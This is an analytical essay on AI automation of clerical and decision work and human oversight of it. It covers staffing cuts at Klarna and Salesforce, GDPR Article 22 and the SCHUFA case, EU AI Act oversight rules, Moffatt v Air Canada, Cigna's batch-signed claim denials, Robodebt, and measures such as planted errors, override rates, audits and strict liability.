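Klarna made headlines by hiring two freelancers, but over roughly the same period its own workforce fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 through attrition and a hiring freeze, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. Klarna credits AI, although investors were also pressing it to cut costs. News outlets don't report every vacancy a company leaves unfilled, so a collection of news stories will overrepresent reversals and underrepresent lasting cuts.

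Large cuts sometimes make news, especially when the company sells AI. Customer Experience Dive reports that Salesforce reduced its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, and that its chief executive credited AI agents. The cut of about 4,000 jobs is almost 90 times the number Commonwealth Bank restored.

Job advertisements are better evidence of cuts that companies don't announce. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* finds that American advertisements for customer service jobs are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs are above theirs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, similarly suggest that AI may be affecting the American labour market through slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

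News stories can also miss reversals. An executive who cut too many people has little reason to announce it, and can quietly bring them back through a supplier or under a new job title. Companies that made cuts in 2026 have had little time to find out whether they cut too many jobs.

A company that rehires may only have cut jobs too early. Commonwealth Bank cut jobs before its workload had fallen enough, and Klarna's bot at first couldn't tell customers why the company had refused them a service. A better bot could fix both problems, and the companies could then cut the same jobs again. Other reasons for keeping people may last longer. Some customers will want to speak to a person however good the bot is, and a company may have to compensate customers its bot misinforms, as Air Canada did after its chatbot invented a refund policy.

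Rehiring also depends on whether people with the right skills are still available. Brown points out that when companies outsourced their computing departments, the supplier's staff kept doing the work, so the companies could later hire the expertise back. When a machine takes over, nobody keeps practising the work, which is again Catalini and colleagues' "Missing Junior Loop". Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision soon enough to keep its staff, and Ford could still find 350 engineers who had learned the work before it was automated. A company that discovers in fifteen years that it needs people again may find far fewer to hire.

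## Law and liability: who must answer, and whether required reviewers really check

Some laws require human involvement. Crew rules keep two pilots in an airliner, and Medicare requires a physician to do the final read of a scan. Other laws only make a firm pay for its errors and leave it to decide how to prevent them. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but no law required the airline to have a person read the chatbot's answers.

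### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the refusal of a loan can. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

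The ban has wide exceptions. A firm may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

Reviewing only the decisions that customers contest often takes much less staff time than keeping a human in the loop for every decision. Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 applicants a year and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing every refusal would take 50,000 hours. If 2% of those applicants object, reviewing only their cases would take 1,000. Where an exception permits fully automated decisions, Article 22 therefore favours limiting human review to the cases customers contest.

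The SCHUFA case concerned a lender that might seem to have a human in the loop already. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighted her data, which it called a trade secret, and said it only supplied information for its customers' decisions. But the German court hearing her case had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that when a lender draws so strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* notes that the duties now fall on the agency, not just the lender.

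Article 22 therefore still applies to the score when a bank employee signs whatever it implies. Guidance from European data protection authorities supports this, since it requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Neither the judgment nor the guidance sets how often a reviewer must disagree with the machine.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with suitable competence, training and authority. In most cases nobody has to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately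 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exemptions for some police and border work.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Out-Law's *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the requirements that legislators agreed to postpone. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for AI in listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the listed areas include employment, education and credit assessment. They don't cover an ordinary shop's refund agent.

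American states have gone further in health insurance. Many already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds, and several have passed laws aimed at AI. Since January 2025, California has let only a physician or another qualified clinician deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Neither law stops software from approving claims, so the cheapest legal arrangement is to let software approve them and have clinicians decide on denials. This makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

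### Laws that make the firm pay

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the bot had linked to a page with the correct rule. As the tribunal understood its case, the airline also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

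The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it applies an ordinary rule about careless statements to a chatbot's statements.

This liability gives an airline little reason to put people back on the chats. Suppose one chat in 10,000 produces a mistake that costs C$812, and every affected customer claims. The liability is then about eight cents per chat, which covers about ten seconds of a clerk's time at C$30 an hour. If only one affected customer in 20 claims, it covers half a second. By the rule for when review pays, the airline should fix the bot, or make it quote the fare rules word for word, rather than have clerks read the chats.

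Liability can be much larger when a machine injures someone. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that holds software makers liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial harm, such as a loan that software wrongly refused.

How much of this liability a firm bears depends on its insurance, and insurers are split. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Since January 2026, insurers that use standard wording from the data company Verisk have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

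Other insurers sell AI cover separately. Armilla, a company that tests AI systems, offers a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It pays when a system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received would not necessarily be covered if the bot was performing as expected overall.

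Some malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis unless a physician has reviewed it, which gives hospitals a direct reason to keep physicians reviewing. But Berkley's broadest exclusion applies to any use of AI, so a firm with that policy would be uninsured even if a clerk had approved the output. The firm could avoid AI, buy separate cover or accept the risk. A human reviewer would help only by preventing mistakes.

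### Three hundred thousand signatures

The health insurer Cigna shows how a firm can employ the reviewers the law requires without getting much review. According to internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to about 100 hours of work, compared with about 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

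The software behind the denials, called PXDX, compared each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it, and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the reviews came after the care was given, it never stopped anyone from getting care. The Hospitalist reports that two members have sued the company in California over a state rule that requires a thorough, fair and objective review.

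The speed shows that the doctors weren't checking, but not that the denials were wrong. A former executive who helped create PXDX said the list picked out only claims Cigna had a right to refuse. But some denials were mistaken. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that Cigna called medically unnecessary, although the test had found the vitamin deficiency his doctor suspected. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

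Cigna's own figures help explain why the signatures were so quick. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected this to add about 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. The table is based on a processing cost of $200, an appeal rate of 5% (Cigna's estimate for PXDX denials in general), and the assumption that every appeal succeeds.

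| | Pay every claim | Review each claim properly, then deny | Deny unread, review appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs saved | $0 | $2.40m | $2.28m |
| Cost of review | $0 | $3.56m | $0.18m |
| Net gain to the insurer | $0 | −$1.16m | $2.10m |

If the law had forced Cigna to review each claim properly, continuing to pay them all would have been cheaper. A requirement for real review can therefore protect patients by making small denials unprofitable, even if the reviewers never catch an error. A signature requirement without enforcement does not protect them in this way, and the new state laws on AI will depend on enforcement as much as the old ones did.

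Few patients appeal, so leaving them to check refusals isn't much protection either. ProPublica later reported on a congressional committee's letter about Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older Americans. Patients there appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Those cases involve larger sums than PXDX did, which probably explains why more people appealed.

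### Do required reviewers usually check?

Cigna could be an unusually bad case. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence mostly contradicts this.

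Some of that evidence concerns automation bias, as when radiologists followed wrong suggestions on mammograms. The rest concerns people who overrule a machine badly. In Kentucky, for example, software gave judges a risk score for each defendant, and the law recommended release without cash bail for those with low or moderate scores. Judges departed from that recommendation more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with similar scores. Giving officials the final decision can therefore reintroduce prejudice, and a high override rate may be no better a sign of careful review than a low one.

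Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt software they shouldn't use at all. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then have a chance to reject the plan.

The review does not show that people can't oversee algorithms, because much of its evidence comes from short experiments, with the limits discussed earlier, and from simple risk scores. The Swedish radiologists who read mammograms with AI were certainly not rubber-stamping, since they recalled fewer than half of the women whom the software rated most likely to have cancer. But a typical oversight law does nothing to make a reviewer's job similar to theirs.

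### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent errors may still be useful to a firm as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to a technical system takes the blame for its failure and protects its reputation, though that person may have had little control over it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447 and the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979.

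A clearer case came in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving, and months earlier it had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about the way attention fades in this job. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

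The operator was partly at fault, but Elish's idea still applies because it describes how blame gets divided when a company designs a job that people predictably do badly. Green gives an office example in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor detective work.

A firm can shift blame to a human reviewer more easily than it can shift damages. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so a refund clerk's signature doesn't protect the shop from being sued, though it may protect the managers' reputations. A doctor who signs off on a machine's output can face a malpractice claim or lose a licence. When reviewers bear such risks personally, the firm has a reason to keep them even if they never improve a decision.

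### Robodebt: what happened without the reviewers

The best case for human review comes from Australia, where the government removed it. Australia pays unemployment and other benefits according to a person's income in each fortnight, but its tax office records income by the year. Since 1991 the welfare agency had compared the two sets of records to find people it might have overpaid.

In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe the old procedure, in which a compliance officer carried out each investigation. The officer first asked the person for payslips and then, if necessary, wrote to the employer. The officer could divide annual income evenly across the fortnights only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The agency had enough staff to investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year this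 way.

The automated scheme, which people soon called Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015 and went online in July 2016. It sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to find and enter the payslips themselves, sometimes from six years earlier. If they didn't, the system divided their annual income by 26 and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It then bills the person A$5,850, although they owe nothing.

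People with irregular work were the most likely to need benefits, and averaging was least accurate for them. The scheme also treated silence as agreement, although many former recipients had moved and never got the letter. It appeared to save money largely because it shifted the work of checking from trained staff to people who often couldn't do it.

The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, and in 2020 it cancelled every debt based on averaging. *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report, counts A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Information Age reports that even more people, 526,000, received debt notices, and that the debts are known to have contributed to the suicides of two young men.

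In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. According to The New Daily (2026), A$475 million of this will go to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. That is about A$5,500 for each of the 433,000 people, enough to have paid for many hours of a compliance officer's time. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the planned savings from the whole package of measures that included the scheme at A$1.5 billion.

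A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm". But the officers who had previously done the work protected people mainly by following a better procedure. If they had been told to average everybody's income, they would have produced the same false debts more slowly. Staff noticed the problem, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department in 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly, but it continued for more than two years.

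In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, one lawyer summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The inquiry's broader recommendations on automation call for published rules and algorithms, a clear way to have a decision reviewed, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions, but none requires an official to approve every case.

### How to make a review real

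Reviewers could check better if they had enough time, the authority to disagree, and a manager who measured their work. There is evidence for each, though little of it comes from offices.

Extra time seems to help reviewers if they spend it thinking for themselves. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), participants chose healthier ingredients for a meal with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. A firm that wants careful reviewers may have to make their work slower and less pleasant.

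The best field evidence on authority comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval. Cigna's doctors never opened the file, but the Allegheny staff had information that the software lacked and permission to use it.

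To keep screeners alert, airports use software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener at once whether they caught one. Airports do this because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in one image in 100. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses. It is hard to show that the fake weapons help screeners catch more real ones, because real ones are so rare.

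The firm could test the clerk who checks invoices in the same way. Suppose the AI gets 0.2% of invoices wrong and the firm plants errors in another 1%. The clerk then sees six times as many mistakes. After 100 planted errors, the firm knows the clerk's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. At 72 seconds per invoice and $30 an hour, reading those 100 invoices costs $60. But the planted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, or the clerk will learn to spot only the planted ones.

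Override rates take even less work to collect, since the software already records them, but they are easy to misread. If 20 invoices in 1,000 are wrong and the clerk catches 60% of them, the clerk should block at least 12. A clerk who blocks none is probably rubber-stamping. But a clerk who blocks 12 at random also has an override rate of 1.2%, and will usually catch none of the mistakes. A regulator could use the rate to find other cases like Cigna's, then check a sample of the overrides to see whether they were right.

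All of these measures favour keeping a human in the loop, but they also make it more expensive, so a firm that has a choice may prefer to automate fully.

### Audits and strict liability instead

An audit examines the system as a whole, so it can find a faulty method, such as income averaging, that looks reasonable in any single case. It can be used with any arrangement, including full automation. But it can be hard to tell whether required audits are done. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tool, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

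Auditors can also miss the main fault. Meers and colleagues worked for Australia's Ombudsman, which investigated Robodebt in 2017. They criticised its confusing letters and hidden helpline, but accepted that its debts were accurate given the information the agency had. Continuous monitoring works better when the regulator can act on what it finds, as California's did when it barred Waymo from freeways. This holds only if the harm is visible, and false debts are harder to see than closed lanes.

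Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm no matter how carefully anyone checked. There is little direct evidence about its effect on AI. The nearest comparison is workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries whoever was at fault. The economists Moore and Viscusi estimated that death rates in American workplaces would be at least a fifth higher without it. But Fishback (1987) found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose when states moved to no-fault rules in the early twentieth century, possibly because mine owners couldn't watch scattered miners closely and the miners had less reason to be careful.

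An AI firm is in a better position than a mine owner because it can record everything its system does. Strict liability would give the firm a reason to use whatever prevents the most harm per pound spent. That will increasingly be another piece of software for refunds and invoices, though it may still be a person for rare and very costly mistakes.

Strict liability works only if whoever chooses the arrangement bears the cost. Australia's government paid for Robodebt, but it used taxpayers' money, and the last settlement came eleven years after the pilot.
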